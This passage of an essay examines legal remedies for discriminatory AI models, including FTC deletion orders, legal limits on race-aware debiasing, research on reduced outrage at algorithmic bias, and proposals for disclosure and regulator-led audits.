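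Deleting a model is the remedy that has no equivalent for a human decision-maker. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting only the pictures would have left the company with what it had learned from them. In 2023 the FTC reached a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and barred it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

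Machine bias is easier to deal with in one respect, because a court can order a company to delete a model but cannot make a recruiter forget a prejudice. Deleting the model does not compensate the people it harmed, however, and the company may train a similar one on the same records unless the order covers those too. Staff may also keep habits they picked up from the old model. Destroying everything at once would destroy the evidence of whom the model harmed, so a court should first have a sealed copy preserved.

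The FTC is also less likely to order deletion for bias now. It based its earlier deletion orders on deceptive or unfair business practices, not on a discrimination statute, and it has since renounced cases based on disparate impact. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency now believes it has no authority to allege discrimination without intent. It could still order deletion where a company had lied about its data.

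### When the law restricts the correction

A court order to correct a company's model may conflict with another part of the same law. Alice Xiang argues in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021) that most debiasing methods need information about race or sex, while American law strongly favors decisions made without it. Correcting a biased model could therefore be illegal even when the model itself is legal. Xiang cites a rule that the federal housing department proposed in 2019. It would have protected landlords and lenders whose models used no protected characteristics or close substitutes for them, even though removing those inputs often leaves the bias in place. The department dropped the provision from its final rule.

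The legal scholar Pauline Kim replies in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that paying attention to race while building a model is not always disparate treatment. In the leading case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the candidates who had passed, but it accepted that an employer may consider race when designing a test to give every group a fair opportunity. On this reasoning, retraining a model before anyone applies is much legally safer than changing the scores of people it has already ranked.

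Kim's reply works well for a new label or a different model, since every applicant then faces the same rule. It does not justify separate cutoffs by race, which Congress has banned for employment tests. The law on measures between these two is unsettled, and federal policy has made employers more nervous about it. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the June opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that stops testing has less to explain to the government, but it can still lose to a private plaintiff, and it will not know whether its model needs correction.

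The EU's AI Act explicitly lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias if other data would not suffice and they meet strict safeguards. That permits measurement, but an applicant could still challenge what the developer did with the result.

These restrictions can make bias harder to correct in a machine than in a person. An employer can train recruiters to notice their own bias without weighting anyone by race, whereas the most direct corrections to a model put race into a formula. But this obstacle comes from the law, and New Haven ran into it with a paper exam, so it does not make machine discrimination different in kind.

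### Laws that wait for complaints

Most discrimination law depends on someone complaining, and people may be less inclined to complain about a machine. In eight studies reported in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues had participants read about either a person or an algorithm discriminating against women in hiring. Participants felt less outrage at the algorithm, mainly because they did not think it was motivated by prejudice. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible for the algorithm's discrimination. The samples included technology workers, so unfamiliarity with software does not seem to explain the result.

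The participants were judging a story about strangers, and the studies did not measure whether victims sue. A woman turned down for a job may be angry whether a person or a machine rejected her. Lack of information may be the bigger obstacle to suing. Many applicants never learn that an employer used AI, and experts quoted by Claims Journal give this as one reason for the small number of lawsuits. New York City received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in the first two years of its law on them, but thousands of people joined the Workday case after the court allowed lawyers to notify them.

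To address both problems, a legislature could require employers to tell rejected applicants that a model scored them, and authorize a regulator to test models without a complaint. The regulator could send matched applications under different names, as Kline's team did with large employers, and demand real applicants' scores from vendors and employers. Pooling those scores across companies would also reveal applicants whom every employer rejects, who may have no reason to suspect that their rejections are connected.
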